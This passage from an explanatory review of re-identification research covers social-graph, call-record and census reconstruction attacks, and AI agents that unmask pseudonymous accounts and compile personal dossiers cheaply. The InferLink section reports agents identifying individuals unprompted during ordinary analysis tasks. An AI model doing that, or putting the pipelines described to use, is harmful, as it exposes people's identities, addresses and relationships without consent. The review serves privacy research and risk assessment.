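The obvious method, picking the friend with the most mutual friends, correctly identified the partner for only 24.7% of users, because it tends to pick a colleague or former classmate from a large group in which everyone knows everyone else. A partner is more likely to know a few people from each part of the user's life. Backstrom and Kleinberg therefore measured dispersion, the number of pairs of mutual friends who are not linked to each other and have no friend in common within the user's network except the user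 and the possible partner.

Suppose Anna shares 20 friends with a colleague, and all 20 know each other, so the dispersion is zero. She shares only six friends with her husband: two colleagues, two relatives and two old classmates. Six people make 15 pairs. The three pairs within the same group know each other and the other 12 don't, so the dispersion is 12. Dividing by the number of mutual friends gives 12 / 6 = 2 for the husband and 0 for the colleague.

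Picking the friend with the highest ratio found the partner for 48.0% of users. A refined version, which gives more weight to mutual friends who score highly, reached 50.6%. Guessing at random would have been right at most 2% of the time, since everyone in the sample had at least 50 friends. The refined version found the partner for 60.7% of married users but only 34.4% of users "in a relationship". For that second group, picking the friend whose profile the user viewed most often worked better, at 44.1%, though only Facebook would have had that information.

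Many of the people wrongly identified as partners were relatives. Counting family members as correct answers raises the overall success rate from 50.6% to 68.8%. The test included only users who had declared a partner, so it doesn't show how well the method could tell who has one.

### What call records reveal

Sapiezynski et al. (2018), in a study of students' phones, observe that two people rarely communicate by chance, though they can be in the same place by chance. Records of calls and texts list the numbers, times and lengths but not the content. *MetaPhone* (Mayer and Mutchler, 2013) compared volunteers' call and text records with the relationship status on their Facebook profiles. Among those with a partner, over 60% called the partner's number most and over 70% texted it most.

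Working out whether someone had a partner at all was harder. When set to identify more than eight in ten people with partners, the program also wrongly flagged one in three single people. If half of all phone owners have partners, about 71% of those it flagged would have one. Only about a quarter of the volunteers had made their relationship status visible to strangers.

In a later study with over 800 volunteers, Mayer, Mutchler and John Mitchell also inferred health details. Stanford News' *Stanford computer scientists show telephone metadata can reveal surprisingly sensitive personal information* (2016) describes a person who had called a cardiologist, a local pharmacy and a hotline for a heart-monitoring device, and therefore probably had an irregular heartbeat. This striking case comes from a small selection of users, so it doesn't show how often such guesses are right.

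At the time, the US National Security Agency was allowed to examine the records of anyone within two steps of a suspect, meaning the suspect's contacts and their contacts. The researchers also estimated that, starting from one phone, this rule would reach roughly 25,000 people, nearly all of whom might never have dealt with the suspect.

A lack of calls or texts is poor evidence that two people are not close. *You Never Call, You Never Write* (2015) compared the call and text logs of 36 people with what they reported about their relationships. Frequent or long calls probably indicated a close tie, but the logs did not always show how close two people were. Couples who live together, for example, may have little reason to call.

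Kqiku and Reinhardt (2023), in *Lengthy Early Morning Instant Messages Reveal More Than You Think*, repeated an earlier study and confirmed that people call and text friends and family more than colleagues and acquaintances. Adding records of instant messages improved the predictions only slightly, which surprised the researchers.

### Recognising someone by their contacts

A pattern of contacts can also identify the person at its centre, even if the publisher has removed all names and personal details. In *De-anonymizing Social Networks*, Narayanan and Shmatikov (2009) matched an anonymous map of who followed whom among 224,000 Twitter accounts to a map of 3.3 million Flickr accounts. They started from "seeds", people the attacker has already identified in both networks.

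Suppose the program is looking for the Twitter account of Dana, a Flickr user, and has already found three of her contacts on Twitter. It finds two anonymous accounts linked to all three contacts, one with 9 links in total and the other with 900. An account with 900 links could easily be connected to Dana's friends by chance, so the program divides the number of shared contacts by the square root of the account's total links. The small account scores 3 / √9 = 1 and the large one 3 / √900 = 0.1. The program accepts the small account only if its score is clearly higher than every other candidate's, a test borrowed from the Netflix attack, and if a search from that account back to Flickr leads to Dana. It can then use Dana's match to find her other friends.

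In trials on pairs of networks with more than 100,000 people each, the attack usually needed somewhere between 15 and 45 seeds to spread. With too few, it stopped after a few dozen correct matches.

In the Twitter test, the attacker had 150 seeds, each with at least 80 links on Flickr. The researchers checked the results on about 27,000 people whose names or usernames showed they had accounts on both sites. The program matched 30.8% correctly and 12.1% wrongly, and left 57% unmatched. These percentages give more weight to people with more links, so they are not simple shares of users.

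Narayanan and Shmatikov report a 12% error rate, measured as a share of all the users tested. The program matched 42.9% of those users to an account, but only 30.8% of users were matched correctly. Its precision was therefore about 72% (30.8 / 42.9), meaning more than a quarter of its matches were wrong. Precision would probably be lower in a real attack, because many Twitter users had no Flickr account and any match for them would be an error.

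Some of the wrong matches still revealed information about the right person. About 41% were direct contacts of that person, and 55% were people who reported living in the same country or, for Americans, the same state. *An Automated Social Graph De-anonymization Technique* (2014) also found that false matches tend to be close to the right person in the network. Its program wrongly matched 37.5% of pairs of different people whose circles overlapped substantially, compared with 0.31% of pairs whose circles hardly overlapped. At the 0.31% rate, comparing someone with 100,000 strangers would still produce about 310 false matches.

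Matching is much easier when both networks come from the same site. The data science company Kaggle ran a contest to predict missing links in an anonymised copy of part of Flickr's network. *Link Prediction by De-anonymization* (2011) describes how the winners collected a fresh copy from Flickr's website and matched the two. Of the contest links they could compare, 98% were also in the fresh copy. By contrast, less than 15% of the relationships overlapped between Twitter and Flickr.

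### Recognising a caller months later

Some companies regularly replace the codes in their records so that nobody can link one month's data to the next. In *Interaction data are identifiable even across long periods of time*, Creţu, Monti and colleagues (2022) tested whether people's habits would still identify them, using 35 weeks of call and text records for 43,606 subscribers of a mobile phone company.

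They trained a neural network to turn each person's week into a list of numbers, which can be treated as a position in space. The training compared two weeks from one person with a week from someone else, and penalised the network by

max(0, distance between the same person's weeks − distance to the other person's week + λ).

The penalty is zero only if the same person's weeks are closer together than two different people's weeks by at least the margin λ. To find a target, the attacker runs a known week of the target's records through the network and picks the person in the anonymous data whose output is nearest.

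| What the attacker knows about one week | Correct with records 1 week apart | Correct with records 20 weeks apart |
|---|---|---|
| The target's own calls and texts | 14.7% | 5.8% |
| The same, plus the contacts' calls and texts | 52.4% | 24.3% |

So most of the attack's success came from other people's records. With 16 weeks of known records instead of one, the attacker could identify 66% of people. Accuracy dropped in weeks with a national holiday, which suggests that the network had learned people's weekly routines.

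Someone with access to the target's phone could get the information in the first row. The second row also requires records of the contacts' dealings with third parties, which a phone company or an intelligence agency might have. Everyone the attacker looked for was in the dataset, and the program always chose somebody, so even in the best case in the table it picked the wrong person 48% of the time.

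An older method that Creţu and colleagues ran on the same data had an AUC of 0.868, but it found the right person among 43,606 only 0.3% of the time, because picking one person out of that many is much harder than telling two people apart.

The same approach worked on Bluetooth records, which show whose phones were near each other. Contact-tracing apps collected similar data during the COVID-19 pandemic, often with identifying codes that changed. Among 587 university students, the attack identified 26.4% from their own encounters alone. That is higher than the 14.7% for phone subscribers, but the attack had far fewer students to choose from.

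## What do AI agents change about re-identification?

Most of the attacks described so far needed a specialist to write a program for one kind of record, such as call logs or film ratings. An AI agent is a language model that can use tools, such as web search, and choose its next step based on what it finds. It can work from ordinary text, and its user only has to describe the task.

This matters because most people's best protection was the work it took to trace them. US law calls this practical obscurity, where facts may be public but are so scattered that hardly anyone would bother to collect them. *AI Agents Enable Mass Profiling* (Paleka, Lermen et al., 2026) argues that cost has always protected privacy online, because the average person was never worth investigating. Courts have protected this kind of privacy too. In 2014 the Court of Justice of the European Union ordered Google to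 remove a link to a 1998 newspaper notice about a man's debts, although the notice was public.

An attacker who wants to make money will trace someone only if

chance of success × value of the answer > cost of the search.

A fraudster who expects to make $50 from each person they can name would lose money by hiring an investigator who charges $280 per search and succeeds half the time, because each search would bring in only $25 on average. An AI agent that succeeds just as often for $4 per search would make a profit, even if it found nothing that the investigator couldn't have found. Cheaper searches matter less to people whom someone already had a strong reason to trace, such as a dissident sought by a state that could always afford an investigator.

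### Naming the owner of an account

In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested how well an agent could name the people behind accounts on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. They chose 338 users whose identities they knew because the users had linked to their own LinkedIn pages. A language model summarised each user's posts and removed names, usernames and personal links, but kept details such as employers and interests. The agent then searched the web for someone who fitted the summary.

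The agent named 226 people correctly and 25 incorrectly, and gave no answer for almost all the others. Its recall was 67% and its precision 90%. Each search cost between $1 and $4, or about $1.50 to $6 per correct name.

Lermen and colleagues stress that these people were much easier to identify than most users of pseudonymous accounts. Someone who links to their LinkedIn page isn't hiding, and certainly has a page for the agent to find. The agent did worse on two smaller groups of Reddit users (academics and people discussing their careers), with recall of 25–52% and precision of 72–90%. For ethical reasons, the researchers did not try to identify anyone on either site who was trying to stay anonymous, so nobody knows how well the agent could identify a careful whistleblower.

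### Extract, search, reason, calibrate

When an agent searches the web freely, it is hard to tell which part of the process leads to a re-identification. Lermen and colleagues therefore also built a program with four separate stages, and used it to match 987 LinkedIn profiles against a pool of about 89,000 Hacker News accounts. The program starts with a named person and looks for that person's anonymous account, as a stalker might.

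In the extract stage, a language model reads an account's posts and writes a short profile of the author, with details such as jobs, places and interests. Older methods needed data already arranged in columns.

The search stage turns each profile into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. The program compares two embeddings, a and b, by their cosine similarity,

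(a · b) / (|a| × |b|),

which is 1 when the lists point in exactly the same direction. A user who writes about "keeping a hospital's databases running" can therefore come out close to a LinkedIn profile that says "healthcare data engineer", although the two phrases have no words in common. The comparison is cheap enough to run on all 89,000 accounts, and the program keeps the 100 closest.

In the reason stage, a language model reads the shortlist and picks the best match or none, and a stronger model checks the choice. This stage can't recover an account that the search missed. In another test, with shortlists of 15, the right account was missing from the shortlist for about a fifth of people, so recall could not exceed about 80%.

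The calibrate stage gives each match a confidence score, and the attacker acts only on matches above a chosen threshold, as in the Netflix attack.

| Method | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|
| Netflix algorithm, adapted | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Extract and search only | 26.3% | 4.4% |
| All four stages | 54.2% | 45.1% |

Reasoning helped most at the strictest threshold, where it raised recall tenfold. Embeddings are good at finding people who resemble the target but poor at identifying which one is the target.

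To use the Netflix algorithm here, the researchers had to reduce each person to a checklist of 332 attributes, such as programming languages, cities and schools, so the 0.1% is not a fair measure of how well it does its original job. It still ranked the right account first for 5.1% of people, but its scores barely indicated which matches to trust. The comparison shows that free text, which was nearly useless for automatic matching before, is now well suited to it.

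### Bigger crowds and shorter histories

Recall fell slowly as the pool of candidates grew. At 90% precision, it dropped from 68.3% with 1,000 candidates to 55.2% with 89,000, or about 7 percentage points for each tenfold increase. Lermen and colleagues extrapolate this trend to recall of about 45% with a million candidates and 27% with 100 million. The forecast for 100 million is for a pool more than 1,000 times larger than any they tested, and Rocher and colleagues' forecasts were often far off when extrapolated that far.

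The amount a person has written matters more. In a second test, Lermen and colleagues took 9,781 Reddit users who had discussed films both in a large general forum and in at least one of five smaller ones. They split each user's posts into two accounts, one for the large forum and one for the smaller forums, and tried to match the two using the film discussions. At 90% precision, recall was 3.1% for users whose two accounts had only one film in common and 48.1% for those with ten or more. Overall recall was 8.5%, because nearly half the users had only one film in common. The researchers had already excluded users with none, whom this method could not have matched.

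In these tests every target had a matching account in the pool, which a real attacker can't count on. Let π be the share of targets who are in the pool. Of these, the program matches a share T correctly and a share W wrongly. It also names somebody for a share F of the targets who are absent. Then

precision = πT / (πT + πW + (1 − π)F).

A program with T = 45%, W = 0.45% and F = 0.5% has a precision of 99% if every target is in the pool, but 47% if only one in a hundred is.

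Lermen and colleagues report that their method would still find 9% of the findable people at 90% precision if only one target in 10,000 had a match. According to the formula, with T at 9%, the program could then name somebody for only about one in a million people without a match. The researchers tested about 5,000 such people, so they must have seen no false matches among them at that threshold. But a program that falsely matches one in 5,000 could easily produce no errors in such a test, and its precision would be about 4%. The test supports the claim that false matches are rare at the strictest setting, but it doesn't support the claim of 90% precision.

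### Netflix and AOL again

In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) tested whether general-purpose agents could repeat the Netflix attack without a purpose-built algorithm. They drew random pools of 1,000 subscribers and took two to eight ratings from each target's record. To imitate faulty memory, they changed about half the ratings by one star and moved the dates by up to 21 days. The agent had to find the target's record in the pool.

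| Films the attacker knows | Older algorithm | GPT-5 | Claude 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 56.0–60.2% | 79.2% | 53.3% |
| 4 | 90.5–91.8% | 94.8% | 97.3% |
| 8 | 98.3–98.8% | 99.0% | 97.3% |

The widely quoted comparison is 79.2% against 56.0%. The lower figure comes from a version of the older algorithm that allowed dates to be wrong by at most 14 days, although the test included errors of up to 21 days. The version that allowed 21 days scored 60.2%, which is a fairer figure to compare with 79.2%.

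GPT-5 did well with two films because it used weak clues, such as slightly closer dates, to choose between similar records. Claude 4.5 often left several candidates unresolved, and its results varied widely between the three pools. With four or more films, the agents were about as accurate as the older algorithm, so their main advantage was that nobody had to design a matching method. The agents' task was easier than the original because they searched only 1,000 records instead of the full dataset.

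The agents had a harder task with the search logs that AOL released in 2006, because they had no list of candidates. Ko and colleagues removed histories in which people had searched for their own names or otherwise identified themselves. From the rest, they chose 40 with repeated searches about the same places, jobs, institutions or unusual interests. An agent with web search named ten people whose identities the researchers could support with public evidence. One of them had repeatedly searched for topics in a specialised profession, local institutions and particular kinds of venue. Each clue fitted many people, but public records pointed to only one person who fitted all of them.

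The researchers picked histories that were rich in clues, so ten out of 40 does not estimate the rate for AOL users in general. The ten people also did not confirm the matches. But the searches were twenty years old, which shows how a dataset that once took too much work to exploit can become easy to exploit long after it is too late to withdraw it.

### Identification without a request

All these attackers set out to identify somebody. Ko and colleagues also built a test called InferLink to see whether an agent would identify somebody while doing other work. Each case contains a source without names and a second source with overlapping clues, which together point to one person. Sometimes the researchers asked the agent to identify that person, and sometimes they gave it an ordinary analysis task.

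Claude 4.5 identified the right person in 16 of 20 cases during ordinary tasks, and GPT-5 did so in 19 of 20 when asked to. Ko and colleagues found that agents made more identifications when asked, but the gap between these two figures doesn't measure that effect because they come from different models.

A manager might, for example, give an agent an anonymous staff survey and a staff directory, and ask why one office is unhappy. The agent might explain that the complaint about childcare comes from the only employee there who has just returned from parental leave. The manager then knows who complained, without having asked and perhaps without wanting to. Practical obscurity offers no protection here, because identifying the employee takes no effort beyond the work the manager had already requested.

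InferLink shows that agents often make the connection when the clues are there. All its cases were designed to contain such clues, so it can't show how often these clues occur in ordinary office work.

### The Anthropic interviews

In December 2025 the AI company Anthropic published 1,250 interviews about how people use AI at work, after removing some identifying details. The computer scientist Li used an agent on 24 interviews in which scientists had described particular research projects, and matched six of the interviews to published papers and so to their authors. Lermen and colleagues then used an agent to try to identify 33 scientists who had talked about their past research. The agent named 11 of them, and the researchers judged nine of the names correct.

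The nine matches make up 27% of the 33 scientists who discussed research they had probably published, and 7% of all 125 scientists in the collection, the total CyberScoop used. The researchers also had to judge the matches themselves, by comparing each transcript with the named scientist's academic profile.

Wen and Li (2026), in *AGENTDOXX*, extended the attack to all 1,250 interviews, most of them with people in other kinds of work. After several rounds of checking, they verified 43 matches, or 3.4%. Some other guesses may have been right but impossible to verify, so 3.4% is not an upper limit on the risk.

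To get a test with known answers, Wen and Li created 822 artificial interviews based on real people. These people had taken part in a Reddit forum where users answer questions about their lives, and had linked to web pages about themselves. A language model used facts from those pages to write interviews in the style of Anthropic's. The researchers removed direct identifiers and blocked search results from the forum. People asked to tell the artificial interviews from real ones were right 49.3% of the time, about what chance would give.

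Wen and Li tried 15 combinations of models and settings. The best five named the right person in 47.0–48.3% of the interviews. Two of the five used open-weight models, which people can run on their own computers, where no AI company can monitor the requests.

Web search accounted for much, but not all, of this success. Without search, three open-weight models identified 15–28% of the people using only what they had learned in training. Search improved precision and recall for all four models tested with and without it. Finding the right page was harder than recognising it, since the agent named the right person more than 88% of the time once that person appeared in a search result.

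Some models' confidence ratings help show which names are right. In six of the setups, keeping only the names that the model had rated "high" or "very high" raised precision from 18–45% to 89–97%. An attacker could use these ratings to discard the weaker guesses without checking them.

However, the same rating can correspond to different accuracy in different models. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 97% of the time when it rated a name "very high", but only 44% of the time when it rated one "high". DeepSeek-V4 Flash's "very high" ratings were right 99% of the time with search and 55% without it. An attacker would have to test a model on known people before relying on it.

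The gap between 48% and 3.4% is probably due to how much the agent could find online. Wen and Li wrote every artificial interview from public pages, so the agent always had something to find, but many of Anthropic's real interviewees may have no public page that mentions the work they described. The 48% figure is a better guide to the risk for a film critic with a personal website, and the 3.4% figure to how many people an attacker could identify in a collection of ordinary interviews.

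### Starting from a name

An agent that starts with a nameless record has to find one person among everyone the record could describe, and it may fail because that person has left no public trace. If it starts with a name instead, it can search for anything connected to that person, including what relatives and friends have posted. This second task is mostly attribute inference, and the agent's typical mistakes are confusing two people or reading too much into a clue.

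Paleka and colleagues, some of whom also worked on the Hacker News tests, built an agent of this kind that used only sources anyone can query online. Antipov (2026), in *Интернет помнит всё, а ИИ знает, где искать. Эпоха цифровой анонимности заканчивается*, reports that these included social media, public registers and paid databases, some of which search leaked data. The agent needed a name and enough detail to distinguish the person from others with the same name.

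The researchers made dossiers on about 140 volunteers. The average dossier had about 12,800 words and 12 photographs, and cost around $100 to produce. The 89 volunteers who read their dossiers in full and answered a questionnaire rated them 8.2 out of 10 for accuracy on average. The median volunteer found 11 surprising items, and 27% thought the information could do serious harm.

The agent found some things that volunteers thought they had hidden. It put together the dates of one man's relationships and found that two of them overlapped, which revealed an affair. It worked out a home address from an email domain made up of the street's initials and the house number. It connected one volunteer to their father, although neither had ever publicly mentioned being related, and found that another volunteer's father had disappeared years earlier. It could also infer where programmers lived from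 the time zones stored with their changes to software.

One volunteer tried to mislead the agent by planting false clues. According to 爱范儿's *AI 已经能开盒所有人* (2026), a Chinese article on the study, these included changing their birth year and home town and thanking an invented girlfriend in a research paper. The agent noted in its dossier that the person seemed to be hiding information deliberately. Only the girlfriend decoy had any effect, making the agent spend about 5% more. This was a single trial, so other decoys might work better.

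### How often the dossiers were wrong

About 97% of the volunteers found at least one error. A detailed check of the dossiers on 20 people found that around 3% of the statements were false and another 2% could not be settled, Antipov reports. The two results are compatible, because a long dossier gives the agent many chances to make a mistake. If each statement has an independent 3% chance of being false, the chance of at least one error in 100 statements is

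1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 95%.

Some errors were harmless. For example, a family had made a Facebook account for its cat, and the agent identified the cat as a volunteer's sister. But in another dossier, it wrongly accused someone of exaggerating their achievements, which the volunteer thought could end a career. 爱范儿 reports that 13% of the false statements assessed could have done serious harm. A dossier with 300 statements would contain about nine false ones, of which on average at least one could be seriously harmful. A reader who has found the other statements correct has little reason to doubt the harmful one.

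The volunteers' overall ratings are less reliable than the statement-by-statement check. People know their own address and family, but may not remember every date or old account. More than a third of the volunteers did not complete the questionnaire, and their ratings might have been different.

### The comparison with investigators

To measure the cost saving, Paleka and colleagues hired three professional investigators. The investigators and the agent answered 88 questions about seven of the volunteers, on topics such as family, relationships and where they lived. The investigators could use their usual tools, including paid databases and AI.

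| | Cost per person investigated | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Investigators, after about four hours | $284 | 55% |
| Agent, small budget | $16 | 55% |
| Agent, larger budget | $70 | 78% |

At the same score, the agent cost about 18 times less (284 / 16 ≈ 18). With the larger budget, it also answered 15 questions that no investigator had solved.

Seven people are too few to show how well the agent would do on the general public. The 88 questions are also not independent tests, because a long public trail makes a dozen questions about the same person easier at once. Antipov notes that the investigators could not interview witnesses or visit places, which are ordinary parts of their job. The $16 presumably covers running the agent but not building it. Someone investigating one neighbour would have to pay to build the agent or get it from someone else, while an organisation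 investigating thousands of people could spread that cost. The evidence for a large saving on online research is therefore good, but the exact factor of 18 could change a lot with other people and questions.

The volunteers' median estimate was that a person would need 30 hours to produce a dossier like theirs. At the investigators' average rate of $72 an hour, that would cost $2,160. Dossiers on all 10,000 residents of a town would cost about $22 million this way, and about $1 million with the agent. A million dollars is too much for most stalkers and small firms, but a government or a large company could easily afford it. The 30-hour figure is a guess by people who mostly don't investigate others for a living, and 12% of them doubted that a professional could produce the dossier at all.

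Companies are developing similar tools that start from a photograph. Lacsina reports in *This AI can search the web and piece together your life* that Clearview, a face recognition company, is testing one that uses a matched face to find possible addresses, employers, aliases and online accounts.

An attacker can also combine the two kinds of search by finding the name behind an account for a few dollars and then ordering a dossier on that name. If the first step has a precision of 90%, one dossier in ten will be about the wrong person. Everything in that dossier could be true of the person it describes, so checking its facts would not reveal the mistake.

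## When does a correct guess count as a privacy loss?

An attacker can be right about someone without having learned anything from that person's data. *Towards Better Attribute Inference Vulnerability Measures* (Francis and Wagner, 2025) gives the example of a published dataset about people's jobs in which 98% of the construction workers are men. Someone who uses it to guess each construction worker's sex can be right 98% of the time by always answering "male". That guess would work just as well on a construction worker who isn't in the dataset.

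A guess based on general knowledge can still hurt someone. Between the 1950s and the 1970s, a large American study established the link between smoking and cancer. *An In-Depth Examination of Requirements for Disclosure Risk Assessment* (Jarmin, Abowd and colleagues, 2023) points out that insurers may have charged smokers more as a result. The study changed what insurers could infer about every smoker, including the millions who never took part. Whether those smokers also lost some privacy depends on what privacy is supposed to protect.

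### Dalenius's ideal and Dwork's objection

In 1977, the Swedish statistician Tore Dalenius proposed that nobody should be able to learn anything about a person from a statistical release that they couldn't have learned without it. By this very strict standard, the study violated the privacy of every smoker.

In 2006 the computer scientist Cynthia Dwork showed that no useful release can meet Dalenius's standard. In her example, an attacker knows only that the radio presenter Terry Gross is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman. Once somebody publishes that average, the attacker can work out Gross's exact height, whether or not anyone measured her for the statistics.

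The argument applies to any release from which people learn something. Let w be a number that readers learn from the release and couldn't have guessed, and let s be a secret number about someone. An attacker who has somehow obtained s + w can't work out s before the release, but can subtract w afterwards. This could be ruled out only if readers learned nothing new from the release. Few attackers have such a sum, but the smoking study worked in much the same way, because the insurer could combine the findings with what it already knew about who smoked.

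### What a person's own record adds

Dwork instead asked how much a person's participation changes what others can learn. *Toward a Principled Framework for Disclosure Avoidance* (2025) applies this idea to official statistics. An agency should count an inference as a disclosure risk only if it draws on information leaked from the person's own record, and the agency decides how certain the inference has to be. A smoker who stayed out of the study therefore lost no privacy. If a smoker did take part, the agency would have to separate what the study revealed about smokers in general from what it revealed about that participant.

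The economist Hotz and colleagues prefer to measure absolute risk, the probability that, after the release, an attacker correctly guesses someone's secret, whatever the guess is based on. They compare it to a patient's probability of dying within a given number of months, which any patient would care about. Jarmin and colleagues, most of whom worked for the US Census Bureau, reply that a doctor chooses a treatment by how much it changes that probability.

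They also argue that measuring absolute risk can make a harmless release look like a privacy threat. A neighbour who already knows someone's race and marital status will still know them after the Bureau publishes a rough count of the national population. In 2010, 89% of Montana residents gave their race as white alone, so anyone who knows that a person lives there can guess their race with 89% accuracy. An agency that treated this as a threat would have to withhold the state's racial make-up.

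Another view is that harm depends on how people use an inference. Jarmin and colleagues imagine the Bureau discovering that the main users of one of its products were foreign intelligence agencies trying to manipulate American elections. They think the Bureau would probably stop publishing the product, even if nobody's answers had leaked, but they call this a policy decision separate from confidentiality. The separation makes sense for a statistical office, which controls what it publishes but not what insurers charge. It doesn't help the smoker, who pays the higher premium either way and could be protected only by rules on what information insurers may use.

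### Computing a baseline

Testing whether a guess depends on a person's own record requires a baseline, which is how well an attacker could guess without that record. In *Towards more accurate and useful data anonymity vulnerability measures*, Francis and Wagner (2024) propose the non-member framework for measuring it. They remove some people from the original data, then use everyone else's records to predict the removed people's secrets from the facts they assume an attacker knows. The share of correct predictions is the baseline. They then run the attack on the published data, with the same targets and the same known facts. The baseline can come from any prediction method, and should come from the most accurate one, because no method has access to the person's own record.

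In the invented psychiatric clinic's ten-patient table, for example, the earlier attack names the most common diagnosis among matching patients and is right for seven of the ten on average. For the baseline, the clinic removes one patient at a time and names the most common diagnosis among the remaining matches. If there is a tie or no matches remain, it names the most common diagnosis in the postcode area.

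| Patients | Correct with the patient's record | Correct without it |
|---|---|---|
| Three women in their twenties | 1 | 0 |
| Three men in their thirties | 3 | 3 |
| Three women in their forties | 2 | 2 |
| One man in his seventies | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 7 | 6 |

So the attack has a precision of 70%, against a baseline of 60%. Francis and Wagner compare the two with a measure called precision improvement:

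(attack precision − baseline) / (1 − baseline).

For the clinic, this is (0.7 − 0.6) / (1 − 0.6) = 0.25. The formula gives the share of the baseline's errors that the attack eliminates. An attack with 75% precision against a baseline of 50% scores (0.75 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.5, because it halves the errors from 50% to 25%. An attack with 97% precision against a baseline of 94% also scores 0.5, because it halves the errors from 6% to 3%. The second attacker is right far more often, but most of that success comes from general knowledge. Judging the danger therefore requires both the precision and the improvement.

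### How a weak baseline inflates an attack

If an analyst ignored people's jobs and assumed a guess about sex is right half the time, the construction-worker attack would score (0.98 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.96. With the correct baseline of 98%, it would score zero.

Francis and Wagner found the same mistake in published research. In 2014 Fredrikson and colleagues studied a model that calculates doses of warfarin, a blood-thinning drug, partly from patients' genes. They ran it in reverse to guess patients' genetic markers from their doses and details such as age and race. The guesses were 22% more accurate than guesses based only on how common each marker was. But the researchers also found that the attack was only 3% more accurate for patients whose data they had used to build the model than for other patients, so most of the 22% came from general medical knowledge about dose and genes.

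Xu and colleagues reported in 2017 that they could recover people's movements from hourly counts of phones with 73–91% accuracy, and that home and work were enough to single out over 95% of the recovered traces. But an attacker who starts with someone's home and workplace already knows where that person spends most of the day. Francis and Wagner calculate that ten hours at home and eight at work make up 75% of it, so the attack may have revealed little about anywhere else, but they couldn't get the original data to check.

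Some earlier researchers did leave people out, but made the baseline predictions from anonymised data, which can make the baseline too low. To show this, Francis and Wagner removed 3,039 people from the records of 10,127 bank customers and used the rest to predict each removed customer's card balance from all the other columns. Nearly every prediction was right, probably because the balance equals the credit limit minus the unused credit, and both were in the data. When they made the predictions from an artificial copy of the data instead, only about 20% were right, so someone using that baseline could mistake a balance worked out by subtraction for a privacy leak.

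A baseline can also be too high. If Mary is in the dataset and Nate, who isn't, has an identical record, Mary's record will lead to correct predictions about Nate. Those predictions would look like general knowledge when they come from one person's data. Methods based on broad patterns reduce this problem. When Francis and Wagner duplicated some or all of the bank records, the baseline changed noticeably for only two of the 20 columns.

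### Attacks that are certain about a few people

Without Mr Hale's record, his neighbour could reasonably guess "depression", because it is common in his area, but with the record the neighbour can be certain. Both guesses are correct, so the clinic's score of 0.25, which counts correct guesses, treats them as equal.

If a release shows that all ten men of a certain age and ethnicity in one postcode have cancer, Jarmin and colleagues count that as a breach of confidentiality, even though the other nine men's records alone would suggest that the tenth has it.

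Average precision can hide a serious privacy loss for a few people, so Francis and Wagner's 2025 proposal ranks guesses by confidence. Suppose an attack and a baseline each guess correctly for 60 of 100 people, so the precision improvement is zero. If the attacker's ten most confident guesses are all right, but only seven of the baseline's top ten are, the release has still exposed a few people badly. In the Netflix attack, too, only two of about 50 targets produced confident matches.

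The new measure therefore calculates the precision of both the attack and the baseline at different levels of recall, then combines precision and recall into one score for each. Francis and Wagner tested it with attacks on moderately anonymised data. In more than 25% of the attacks, it showed a risk where the older approach had shown none. Accounting for recall can thus make attacks look stronger, although better baselines often make them look weaker, as with warfarin.

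### Rebuilding census records from tables

The 2010 US census led to the best-known dispute over baselines. The Census Bureau must keep individual answers confidential, but it published more than 150 billion statistics, many of them for single census blocks, some of which had only one resident. To protect people, it swapped some households' records between places before making the tables, and it assumed that combining people's answers into totals would provide the remaining protection.

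Enough counts from published tables can reveal the records behind them. Each count is a sum of unknown numbers, and each unknown is the number of people in a block with a particular combination of sex, age and race. A computer searches for whole numbers, zero or greater, that satisfy all the sums at once.

Abowd, Adams and colleagues (2023), in *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census*, work through a block in Alabama with 16 residents. One table counts one man aged 67 to 69, and another counts one white man of that age:

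n(man, 67–69, white) + n(man, 67–69, Black) + … = 1 and n(man, 67–69, white) = 1.

All the other terms in the first sum must be zero, so the man is white. Another table shows that nobody in the block is Hispanic. The tables also count one Black boy under five. A list by single year of age has one boy aged one and no other boy under five, so they must be the same child. Repeating this kind of reasoning leaves only one possible set of 16 records, although no single table contains a complete record.

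The researchers used 34 sets of tables to reconstruct records for the whole country. These records matched the Bureau's confidential file on block, sex, age group, race and ethnicity for 92% of people, but for only 47% when the match required exact age instead of age group. According to the review *Anonymization*, the Bureau's work is the only documented successful attack of this kind on real published statistics.

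Muralidhar (2022), in *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack*, objected that a practically infinite number of reconstructions fit the tables, each assigning different identities to the records. Abowd and colleagues, who had been studying the question since 2019, calculated how much any two reconstructions could differ. In 70% of inhabited blocks, home to 97 million people, only one reconstruction was possible if ages were grouped. Nationwide, at most 20% of records could differ.

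Both claims can be true. If 30 blocks have two solutions each, there are 2³⁰ (more than a billion) ways to combine them, even if each block's two solutions differ by only a couple of people. Muralidhar's objection is therefore much stronger for exact ages than for age groups. But even a unique solution reproduces the file as it was after swapping, so some records are in the wrong block.

A perfect reconstruction doesn't necessarily reveal anything about a named person. Francis and Wagner give the example of an election in which candidate A gets 500 votes and candidate B gets 600. Anyone can reconstruct all the votes by writing down 500 As and 600 Bs, but this doesn't reveal who voted for whom.

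### Did the census attack beat guessing?

The Bureau's researchers used lists of names, addresses, sexes and ages to connect the records to people. For each named person, they looked for a reconstructed record with the same block, sex and age, and read off the race and ethnicity it listed. In early results, they estimated that an attacker with a perfect list could correctly re-identify 58% of the population. Abowd, then the Bureau's chief scientist, called the findings "conclusive, indisputable, and alarming", according to *shots taken shots returned regarding the census motivation for using differential privacy* (2021), a blog post about the dispute.

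The Bureau had not compared these results with guessing. Ruggles and Van Riper, two critics of the attack, simulated random guesses about the age and sex of people in a block and concluded that chance would explain most of the matches. Jarmin and colleagues found a flaw in the simulation, which counted a guess as correct if it fitted anyone in the block, even someone already matched by an earlier guess. Under that rule, an attacker who answered "50-year-old woman" every time would have scored 57%, although such women were less than 1% of the population. Ruggles still defended the comparison, arguing that a private investigator would give up on the reconstructed data after realising that most of it was wrong. However, most of it was wrong only if the exact age has to match.

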